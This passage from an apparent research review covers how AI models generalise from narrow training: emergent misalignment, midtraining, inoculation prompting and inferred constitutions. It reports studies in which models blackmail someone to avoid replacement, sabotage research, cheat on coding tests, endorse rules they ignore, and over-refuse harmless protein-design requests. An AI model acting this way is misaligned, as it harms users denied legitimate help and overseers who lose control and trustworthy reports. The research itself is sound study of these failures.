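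The gains, measured in percentage points of accuracy, depended on making the precedents binding. After marking the relevant cases, people also gave a verdict of their own, and in the first four groups those verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts from written rules. People apparently recognised which cases were alike and then overrode them. In the AmItheAsshole community, by contrast, only people's own verdicts beat the rules, by 20 points. Chen and Zhang suggest that cases helped less there because the moderators tolerate ambiguous posts.

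These effects are large, but the test favoured cases in one respect. The precedents and the correct answers came from the same randomly shuffled records, so the new cases were mostly of familiar kinds. The experiment shows that cases can convey a group's norms more faithfully than its guidelines do when the new cases are of familiar kinds. It doesn't test how far to extend a precedent to unfamiliar ones.

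### Does keeping the cases avoid the choice?

Suppose the robot infers no rule and only stores the gardener's full complaint: someone crossed newly seeded grass, outside this building, on a Tuesday. The next day it has to decide whether to cross the park, which is also grass, but older and in a different place. If the robot's measure of similarity gives most weight to the surface, it will behave as though the rule were "keep off all grass". If the measure gives most weight to place, the robot will follow "keep off this lawn". If it gives most weight to the day of the week, the robot will follow an artificial rule about Tuesdays. Chen and Zhang's system also uses a similarity measure, since it retrieves cases by comparing numerical representations of their text. People or a language model then check whether each case applies, but their idea of what makes two cases alike also determines how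 broadly a case applies.

Keeping the cases therefore lets the robot put off choosing how broad the rule is until it has to act, which can be very useful. When it later sees a picnic in the park, it can check the original complaint and find that the lawn was newly seeded. A robot that had kept only the rule "keep off all grass" could make an exception for the park, but it would have no record of why the first lawn was different and would keep avoiding every other mature lawn. Courts benefit similarly from long statements of fact. Caputo describes the details that a judgment didn't strictly need as a reservoir for later analogies. Cardozo used the flywheel case this way in 1916, when he picked out the buyer's knowledge of the flaw.

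A robot that acts by comparing new situations with past recordings is hard to predict, because a pedestrian can't guess which of 10,000 recordings it will treat as similar. Common-law courts keep both the ratio (the rule that decided the case) and the facts, so people can plan around the rule and later judges can still revise it. A robot could do the same if it stored each inferred rule with the recordings behind it.

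## How far do language models generalise from narrow examples?

Training a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, slightly adjusts billions of numerical weights after each batch of examples. Nobody can look up afterwards which rule came from which example, so researchers have to test the model in situations the examples didn't cover to find out how broadly it applies what it learned.

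Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of sample conversations in which an assistant behaves in a chosen way. Like the walks to the office door, these demonstrations fit many rules. If the assistant always writes code with a hidden security flaw, the samples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user whenever you can".

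More samples of the same kind won't separate those two rules. Fine-tuning normally scores only the assistant's replies, so predicting that every request will be about code doesn't improve the score. Given a request for code, both rules predict flawed code, so their likelihoods are equal after ten samples or 10,000. The size principle can't favour the narrow rule here, because the rule doesn't generate the requests. The same problem arose with the robot, where walks to one door could never distinguish "this lawn" from "all grass", so the choice depended on the prior.

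This prior is unwritten and consists of whatever earlier training has made likely or easy for the model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe what looks like an example of this at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In a simulated test where an AI can sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect the model treats such a scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI tend to go.

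### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to put security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then often gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. They call this emergent misalignment. They also followed a smaller model through training, using two such questions. One was whether AI should help humanity or take it over. The other offered the model a single wish, and they measured how likely it was to ask for the torture of its enemies.

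"Emergent Misalignment" found that finetuning a model to write insecure code without telling the user could make it misaligned on unrelated tasks, and used control datasets to find out what in the training mattered. Secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did samples of an assistant giving in to harmful requests or insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Only the undisclosed flaws and a set of number sequences with sinister associations did. Flawed code alone therefore can't explain the breadth, because the teaching samples contain it too. Those samples, however, don't suggest that whoever wrote the code means harm.

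A later test used a base model, which has been through pretraining but has had no training as an assistant. The researchers varied only the label on the speaker who supplies the code:

| Code in the fine-tuning samples | Misaligned answers, speaker labelled "User_2" | Misaligned answers, speaker labelled "Assistant" |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Insecure | 5.6% | 58.2% |

With insecure code, changing the label made misaligned answers ten times as common. This also counts against the idea that fine-tuning only weakens earlier safety training, since a base model has had none. But weakened safety training may contribute in other cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that people had posted to a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment. The most upvoted ones, which presumably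 contain little malice, also caused it, but to a lesser degree.

Even harmless training examples can make a model more broadly misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became more misaligned on unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. It's hard to see liking bad recorder music as a narrow case of doing harm. Perhaps in the text that models learn from, people with very odd tastes are more likely to be odd in other ways.

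Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested whether a different training procedure could lead a model to learn the narrow lesson. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which control how large a step the weights take at each point in training. They looked for a pair of runs in which one fitted the advice better than the other and also behaved better elsewhere, which would suggest that training can settle on a narrower solution. The gaps they found were small and shrank as they asked more test questions. Usually, the better a run fitted the advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere. They tested only one model and one dataset, and they point out that the runs may all have reached the same solution or several different ones that are equally bad.

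They also found traces of the prior in individual questions. On two large sets of questions, fine-tuned models' scores correlated with the pretrained model's scores at about 0.3 on average. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. So the pretrained model partly determines where the misbehaviour appears, but the fine-tuning data matter too.

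### One set of cheese preferences, two lessons

If a model's prior determines which rule it infers, changing the prior should change what the model learns from the same samples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this with samples in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. That preference could come from valuing affordable things, from valuing American things, or just from liking cream cheese.

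Researchers added a stage before fine-tuning called midtraining, in which a model trains on synthetic documents about how it is supposed to behave and why. They gave one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and gave another copy documents that explained the same preferences by attachment to America. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

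The documents must have caused the difference, but they could have done so in two ways. They might have changed what the model learned from the cheese, or they might have made it more pro-American regardless of the cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

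where T is how strongly the model shows the trait. Suppose 50% of answers show it with neither kind of training, 52% with cheese only, 60% with documents only and 75% with both. Separately, the two add 12 points. Together they add 25, and the extra 13 come from the combination.

A replication across six models and two values found a positive result in seven of twelve cases, one of them marginal, and results indistinguishable from zero in the other five. For Llama, combining documents with cheese added 16 points for America and nothing detectable for affordability. The replicators lacked some of the original data and scoring code, and they ran each condition once. Li and colleagues ran each condition four times and found that documents plus cheese beat documents alone. It seems safe to conclude that midtraining can steer a model's values. Whether it does so by changing how the model interprets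 its samples is less certain, and appears to vary from model to model.

### How much evidence outweighs the prior?

Baines and colleagues also built a larger test, in which a model assigns trading voyages to crews. Under a fictional charter, a crew must be skilled enough and must have made fewer than three voyages that week. Among qualified crews, the one with the fewest voyages that year has priority. The rival rule is to pick the cheapest crew, though the charter never mentions price. They midtrained one model on documents about the charter and then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where both rules picked the same crew. In later cases where the rules picked different crews, it followed the charter 90% of the time. A model midtrained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

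Then they replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that broke the charter to save money. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, the profit model's rate fell to 46%.

Baines and colleagues take this as a sign that midtraining is brittle, and it is if the 164 assignments that break the charter are mistakes or sabotage. But the switch is a reasonable inference, because "pick the cheapest" fits all 8,192 assignments and the charter fits only 8,028. Even if a learner expects 2% of its examples to be wrong, each exception is at least 49 times as likely under the cheapest-crew rule as under the charter, which adds up to about 920 bits of evidence across all 164. A learner with a prior strong enough to outweigh that evidence would also resist almost any correction.

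The exceptions also changed how the model weighed the charter against price. After fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments alone, it chose the charter's crew at much the same rate even when that crew cost far more, as if the charter were a constraint. After fine-tuning with the 2% of exceptions included, the rate dropped steeply as the price difference rose, as if breaking the charter carried only a penalty.

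Midtraining held up somewhat better in a replication of another test from Li and colleagues, which measures how often a model acting as a company's email agent does something harmful to avoid being replaced. With 2% of the fine-tuning samples reversed, the rate for one model rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without midtraining.

### Examples with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues worked on the same kind of misbehaviour in Claude. Their three tests give the model a goal and a chance to pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bait 22% of the time on average. The obvious remedy was to fine-tune it on similar temptations in which the assistant behaves well:

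| Added fine-tuning data | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Assistant resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant resists and discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more samples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

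In both the second and third rows, the assistant resists every temptation to misbehave. The likely difference is that the replies in the third row explain why. The researchers told the model to weigh its ethical duties while it wrote those samples, then deleted the instruction before training. The instruction may have improved the replies in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. But something similar happened with the advice samples, where misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrites each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

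In the advice samples, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. This data worked as well as 28 times as much data in which the assistant itself is tempted, and it did better on a broader test of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on direct temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently learned a rule that was too narrow, something close to "don't give in to temptation in scenarios like these".

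Kutasov and colleagues also changed the prior directly. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well. None of this material was written to target blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

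OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Its researchers midtrained one model on about 340 million tokens of scenarios, taken from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which AIs behave well, and another on scenarios in which they behave badly. The two models differed on questions close to those scenarios. But after training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, they scored about the same on most tests of chat behaviour, and on agentic tasks neither differed significantly from a model with no midtraining. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, whereas Anthropic's models were also trained on harmlessness. This could explain the weaker result if documents affect a model mainly by shaping what it learns from later examples, since OpenAI's models saw few relevant ones. But that explanation is a guess, because the documents also differed.

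Li and colleagues compared explaining rules with adding more of them. They wrote three versions of a model's instructions, all with the same five core rules. The first contained only those rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third used the same amount of text as the second to split each rule into many subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. For one model, this fell from 20% of cases to 2% with explanations and 12% with subrules. For another, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and 2% with subrules.

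### Framing an act as requested

How far a model generalises also depends on the instructions it sees during fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. But the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training sample and removed it for testing, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model then answered in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model tended to answer in Spanish without capitals.

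The method also reduces emergent misalignment. A model trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the samples learned to write insecure code but became much less misaligned elsewhere. The same instruction worked for the recorder solos. A control instruction worded much like an effective one, but without any mention of flaws in the code, did not reduce the misalignment.

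Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the conduct less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. Similarly, people who see a gardener wave a courier across a lawn wouldn't conclude that the courier ignores rules about grass. The suggestion would also explain why training on insecure code does little harm when the user asks for the code for teaching, since the request accounts for the flaws.

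An instruction can explain a habit only if the model already associates the two. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and another called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" was then about as effective against the Spanish habit as an explicit instruction, but "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

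The inoculated trait doesn't disappear. A short system prompt (an instruction at the start of a conversation) about the kind of code the model writes could bring back broad misalignment, even though no similar prompt had appeared in training. The method seems to tie the trait to certain contexts, whose boundaries aren't obvious.

### The default persona

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest why some contexts keep a lesson from spreading to others. A persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour, such as that of a playful mentor or a cautious lawyer. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when nobody gives special instructions, and that this default influences all the others. Training that changes the default should therefore affect behaviour widely, while training under a very different persona should mostly affect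 that persona.

Researchers fine-tuned two small models on four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. For each, they measured how much more often the habit appeared under its training prompt than under other prompts. They also measured, before fine-tuning, how far the model's internal activity under each prompt was from its activity with no system prompt. When this distance was larger, the habit tended to be more confined to its training prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

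The researchers then changed the distance directly, because correlation alone wouldn't show that it matters. Using ordinary web text, they trained a model to answer under the playful-mentor prompt as it would by default, and then taught it to cheat on coding tests under that prompt. Without the first step, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under others, a gap that disappeared when the step was included. The relationship is stronger for some habits than for others, and the researchers warn against using distance to predict exactly how far a given habit will spread.

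The goblin example comes from a real case in which OpenAI rewarded a model for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona, and the model began to mention goblins in conversations where they didn't belong. Zhao and colleagues' model also fits the result from Betley and colleagues, since the label "Assistant" is presumably closer to the default persona than "User_2" is.

### Can anyone predict the spread?

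Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a numerical relationship between how well a model learns a habit in one domain and how often the habit appears in another. They trained five models to give unsafe advice, for instance about medicine, and tested them on subjects such as cooking and home repairs. They did the same with excessive flattery. The two rates fell close to a line

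Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The slope β measures how strongly the habit spreads as the model learns it better. With a slope of 0.63 and, for illustration, an α of −0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice elsewhere 31% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time, the rate elsewhere would be 62%.

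For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes and from different companies. When the researchers left a model out of the calculation, the line predicted its results well for flattery but only moderately well for unsafe advice. The line doesn't come from theory, so each new pair of subjects needs its own measurements.

One change to training did alter the slope for unsafe advice. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers trained only three of them. For medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. If α stayed at −0.5, the lower slope would reduce unsafe advice elsewhere from 62% to 49% for a model that gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and models flattered users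 about as much on new subjects as on the training subjects.

Broad generalisation can also be useful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements well outside the training domains.

### Do models learn rules?

These experiments measure conduct, and none of them shows that a fine-tuned model contains a rule such as "follow the charter" or "harm the user". A loose set of tendencies could produce the same conduct, so saying that a model inferred a rule is a convenient shorthand.

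A model's statements about its rules are also poor evidence of whether it follows them. After the 164 exceptions, Baines and colleagues' model mostly ignored the charter, yet in conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. Another model, which reasoned in writing before it answered, sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheap crew. Anthropic found some evidence to the contrary. Among models trained on documents about the constitution, those that recalled it better also blackmailed less. But this is a correlation across models that had seen different amounts of text, and more text could improve both recall and behaviour.

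The experiments don't show that models generalise broadly because the broad rule is simpler, though there is some support for the idea. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which general misalignment was easier to reach through training than the narrow kind, and more stable once reached. But a rule that is easy to learn doesn't necessarily have a short description. A network might learn "be malicious" easily because its training data contains so much about villains, even if some narrower rule would take fewer bits to describe.

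If a preference for simple solutions makes lessons spread, we might expect a stronger preference to make them spread further. Mukherjee and colleagues varied two standard settings, one that keeps weights small and one that limits how complicated a change training can make. For the model they examined most closely, neither moved the slope by more than 0.13. These settings are crude stand-ins for a preference for short rules, so the result is only suggestive.

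Models also sometimes fail to make a simple generalisation. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They midtrained models on documents that described all its rules, then fine-tuned them on programs that used only four. "Write correct Python 4" is surely a shorter summary of those programs than a list of four rules. Yet as fine-tuning went on, the models made less and less use of four other rules that the programs never demonstrated. They may have treated a feature's absence from every sample as a reason to avoid it, much as the robot did with the unused paved routes. When the researchers added reinforcement learning, one model used the undemonstrated rules more, but still only about 20% of the time, against over 70% for the demonstrated ones.

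A developer who wants a model to learn a narrower rule can instead add training examples that show where the rule stops. When Zhao and colleagues taught Llama to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 60% of its answers under that prompt and in 51% under others. When they repeated the training with some of the model's own earlier, goblin-free answers to ordinary questions mixed in, the rate was 65% under the training prompt and fell to 5% under others.

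## How many written principles does it take to capture observed preferences?

Some researchers look for rules written in English, because nobody can read a rule off a fine-tuned model's weights. They start from records of people picking the better of two answers to the same question. If a short list of principles leads a language model to make the same choices, people can read the list, argue about it and edit it.

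Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turned this into a formal problem. In ordinary constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge answers. Those judgements then serve as training data. The inverse problem starts from the judgements and looks for the constitution c that maximises

agreement(people's choices, model's choices under c), with |c| ≤ n

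Agreement is the percentage of choices that match, |c| is the number of principles, and n is the most that the researchers allow. Their program works in five steps:

1. A language model sees one question, both answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every choice.
2. The program groups proposals with similar meanings.
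3. It keeps one proposal from each group, picked at random, and discards the rest as duplicates.
4. For each remaining principle and each choice, a language model decides whether the principle favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply.
5. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce people's choices, and principles that apply to fewer than 10% of them. It ranks the rest by right answers minus wrong ones and keeps the top n.

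### What the cap limits

The cap n is a crude parsimony prior that gives zero probability to every constitution with more than n principles and doesn't distinguish between the others by length. In the office door example, the long list of banned routes started out much less probable but caught up after enough walks. A hard cap of five, though, excludes a sixth principle however many choices support it.

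The cap limits only the number of principles, so each one can be any length and include any number of exceptions. The 10% minimum is a separate condition on how widely each principle applies.

The ranking also favours principles that apply to many choices, so a less accurate principle can rank higher. In a dataset called PRISM, the principle of preferring the overly long answer applied to 97% of choices and was right about 58% of those, a net gain (right minus wrong) of 15 in every 100 choices. The principle of preferring a numbered list was right 72% of the time but applied to only 18% of choices, so its net gain was 8.

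To choose n, the maximum number of principles, Findeis and colleagues made up a set of choices that followed three rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. With a cap of three, any wrong rule the program picked would take the place of a correct one. A cap of five worked better, and larger caps added little, so they used five.

### The first results

A language model with no constitution already agrees with most people about which answer is better, so ordinary choices are a poor test of whether a constitution adds anything. So in 2024, Findeis and colleagues reversed the choices in one dataset, as if people had preferred the worse answer. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution. With a constitution inferred from 65 choices, it matched 66% of choices it hadn't seen. The older GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same constitutions.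 In a larger run with 324 choices, the constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement from 34% to 61%.

These gains look less impressive because a single principle, "Pick the worse answer," in effect beats the inferred list. Reversing GPT-4o's unaided answers would match about 73% of the reversed choices.

A penalty on description length would also have been much stricter than the cap. Recording a choice between two answers takes one bit. If a constitution predicts 66% of choices, the record shrinks to about 0.925 bits per choice, a saving of 0.075. Suppose each principle takes 40 bits to state, which is modest for an English sentence. Five principles then take 200 bits, which the savings offset only after about 2,700 choices. Yet lists inferred from only 65 choices helped predict new ones, probably because a language model already proposes sensible principles. Those proposals supply much of the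 prior, and the cap adds only a little.

Findeis and colleagues don't claim to have found people's actual reasons. Several quite different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, and any short list loses some detail.

### The same principles with different readers

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with six models on three datasets, keeping 30 principles each time. The models often proposed narrow principles about surface form, such as preferring more specific hashtags or avoiding unnecessary spacing.

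In one case, the median principle applied to 0.4% of the training choices and was right about all of them. Among the test choices, the median principle applied to none, and average accuracy fell from 88% to 59%. These principles are close to gerrymandered, since a feature like hashtags can separate a few observed cases perfectly and have nothing to do with why people chose as they did. (Clifford and colleagues evidently didn't apply the 10% minimum, which would have removed most of them.)

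The improved method discards weak principles early and has the model rewrite middling ones after being shown where they fail. The new principles were broader and more accurate, and many had gained exceptions. For example, one is to prefer concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Yet average agreement with people's choices rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

The gain was small partly because the model applying the principles had been making up for the bad ones. A language model can ignore a bad principle and rely on its own preferences, so part of the 64.5% is due to the model rather than the constitution. When Clifford and colleagues replaced the model with a majority vote among the principles, which can use only what the principles contain, the improvement was larger, from 60.7% to 64.6%.

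Other comparisons support this. The language model and the majority vote picked the same answer only 73% of the time with the original principles and 78% with the improved ones. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time. A single model that read the same principle twice gave the same judgment 81% of the time, so not all of the disagreement between models is noise.

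Different models also produce different principles from the same choices. On PRISM, one model's list included showing that the assistant understands the user's concern, and another's included giving practical advice on cash flow. The two lists matched 65.7% and 66.0% of people's choices.

Under majority vote, agreement with the observed preferences hardly improved beyond 20 to 30 principles. On one dataset it fell, because poor principles began to outvote good ones.

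The number of principles can also be misleading, because how much they can express depends on how they are combined. Suppose 29 principles each favour one of two answers and the majority wins. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree, which asks a series of questions and ends in a verdict, needs at least 2¹⁴ = 16,384 endings to reproduce that vote. If the principles instead have a fixed order of priority and the first one that applies decides, 59 endings are enough. It can therefore take thousands of narrow rules to reproduce the verdicts of a short list of considerations weighed together.

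### Cutting a long constitution

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for overlap among 185 principles. They had a model apply the principles to 1,800 conversations and recorded which answer each principle led it to choose. Principles that repeatedly led to the same answers probably overlapped. After removing redundant principles and those that didn't group reliably with others, they had 14 left.

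The same procedure cut 58 principles from an early Anthropic constitution to 15. The researchers then trained a small model, based on Llama-3-8B, on each of these two lists:

| Test | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Exaggerated caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Handling misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
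| General knowledge (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics (higher is better) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The shorter list did clearly better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and about as well on everything else. Because the test used only one small model, the safest conclusion is that the other 43 principles added little, as we would expect if they were mostly duplicates.

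One of the vaguest of the 185 principles was also among the best at predicting people's choices. "Choose the response that provides the better answer" matched 68.5% of choices in the datasets about helpfulness, compared with 58.6% for the average principle. It has almost no content, so nearly all the knowledge of what people like must have come from the model applying it.

A principle that predicts choices well may still be a poor one to train on. Positively worded principles had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than negatively worded ones. After training, though, the models followed specific, negatively worded principles best and did worst on abstract positive ones about ethics and rights.

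### What agreement rates leave out

Suppose one choice in 1,000 concerns something dangerous, such as instructions for making a poison. A constitution that gets all of those choices wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of agreement. Clifford and colleagues' largest test sets had 400 choices, and about two in three sets of that size would contain no dangerous choice. The 10% minimum in the original method would delete a principle about poisons regardless of its accuracy.

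In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) also point out that principles a model already follows rarely come up in preference data. If both answers are safe, choosing between them can't show that people care about safety. In one dataset, 2.5% of the reasons people wrote for their choices used words related to safety, compared with 10.7% of replies to a survey that asked in general terms how AI should behave. For fairness, the figures were 0.7% and 11.5%.

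Their method therefore uses people's written comments as well as their choices. In one example, a user announces, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask what that means, and the reviewer prefers the longer one. The reviewer wrote that the other answer seemed dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. A program given only the choice might infer instead that people like detail.

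Bell and colleagues built a constitution with five principles from reasons like these and five from the survey, and compared it with ten principles from the original method. Of 51 people who read both lists, 41 preferred the new one for their own use. Of the 45 who thought one list was more morally grounded, 43 chose the new one. Other participants, who rated the principles one at a time, showed little preference for either set, so the people who read both lists seem to have been judging what each list covered as a whole.

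The researchers then trained a model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model with the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other. The two scored about the same on standard tests of knowledge and bias. The experiment didn't test the survey and the reasons separately, but the survey probably did more to reduce harmful answers, since safety came up more often there.

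### One general principle or a detailed list

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much a single principle could do. The principle was roughly "do what's best for humanity", worded nine different ways. They compared it with a detailed list of four principles for each of five worrying traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. They trained one model to score answers using the single principle and another using the list.

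On most tests of those traits, the general principle did nearly as well as the list written for them. It did less well on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where it favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, perhaps because this trait has no obvious link to the good of humanity. On ordinary harmful content, which neither constitution mentioned, the general principle did better than both the list and a model trained on people's judgements of harm.

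Kundu and colleagues also trained a chatbot using the general principle and people's ratings of helpfulness. It was almost as harmless as one trained on Anthropic's usual list of principles and expressed much less desire for power or survival. Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

The general principle worked only with the largest model tested, which had 175 billion parameters. A smaller model apparently couldn't work out what "best for humanity" implied about, for example, an AI that wants to keep its options open. So the number of principles needed to capture people's preferences depends on how much the model reading them already knows.

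Kundu and colleagues warn that a general principle leaves the AI to interpret it. The AI's idea of what is good for humanity presumably comes from its training text and will vary with language and era. Such an AI may seem reliably harmless and then fail in ways nobody predicted.

### What developers now write

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict rules in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's current guidance, though they keep "a minimal set of well-understood rules". They accept that judgement is harder to predict and check, but argue that rules can't anticipate every situation and do damage when a model follows them rigidly. They explain the rules they do set because they believe explained rules generalise better, and the experiments on training with reasons give some support to that belief.

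They also worry that training a model on a narrow rule may give it a broad trait. Suppose a developer trains Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even in unusual cases where this doesn't serve the person. Claude might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and that trait could affect everything it does. This example is hypothetical, but the models that became hostile after learning to write insecure code show that narrow training can have broad effects.

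Askell and colleagues favour firm rules when mistakes would be so severe that people need to be able to predict and check the model's behaviour, when the model's own judgement may not be robust enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. They therefore keep a few absolute prohibitions, which they call hard constraints. The first condition covers many of the rare but serious cases that an agreement rate misses. A program that infers principles from everyday choices is unlikely to find the rules for these cases, so someone has to write them down deliberately.

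In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its reason is that models increasingly need judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update also retires much of the detailed style guidance, keeps firm safety boundaries, and adds advice on using context to work out what people want.

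Alongside the five values, the document still contains a chain of command, defaults and worked examples, so the number of values isn't the number of rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example that fits every plausible reading of "care" can't show which one OpenAI meant, which is the same problem as with the walks to the office door.

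## What harm do overbroad and gerrymandered prohibitions do, and what limits it?

A learner with imperfect evidence will learn some prohibitions that are too broad and some whose boundaries depend on irrelevant features. Overbroad prohibitions do most of their harm by preventing useful actions. Suppose the robot from the office has learned "keep off all grass" and goes round the park on 20 deliveries a day. If each detour takes two extra minutes, the robot loses about 240 hours a year. The parcels still arrive and there is no accident to investigate, so its owner may never find out about the lost time.

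### Over-refusal in language models

This kind of loss is easiest to measure in language models, because researchers can count refusals. Over-refusal means refusing a request that resembles a harmful one but is harmless, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) recounts that the first dedicated test, XSTest, had 250 handwritten prompts and that OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the six recent models it covers answered nearly everything in the classic over-refusal sets.

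Specialist work is harder, because a drug designer and someone building a weapon may use the same vocabulary. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three requests. Each set asks for the same protein-design task and changes only the target. In one set, the targets are a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. In May 2026 they put every request to 19 models five times, and other language models judged the replies. Six of the 19 show the range of refusal rates:

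| Model | Harmless human proteins | Dangerous pathogens | Toxins and the most tightly controlled pathogens | Last rate minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 23.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 66.7 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
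| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.5 points |

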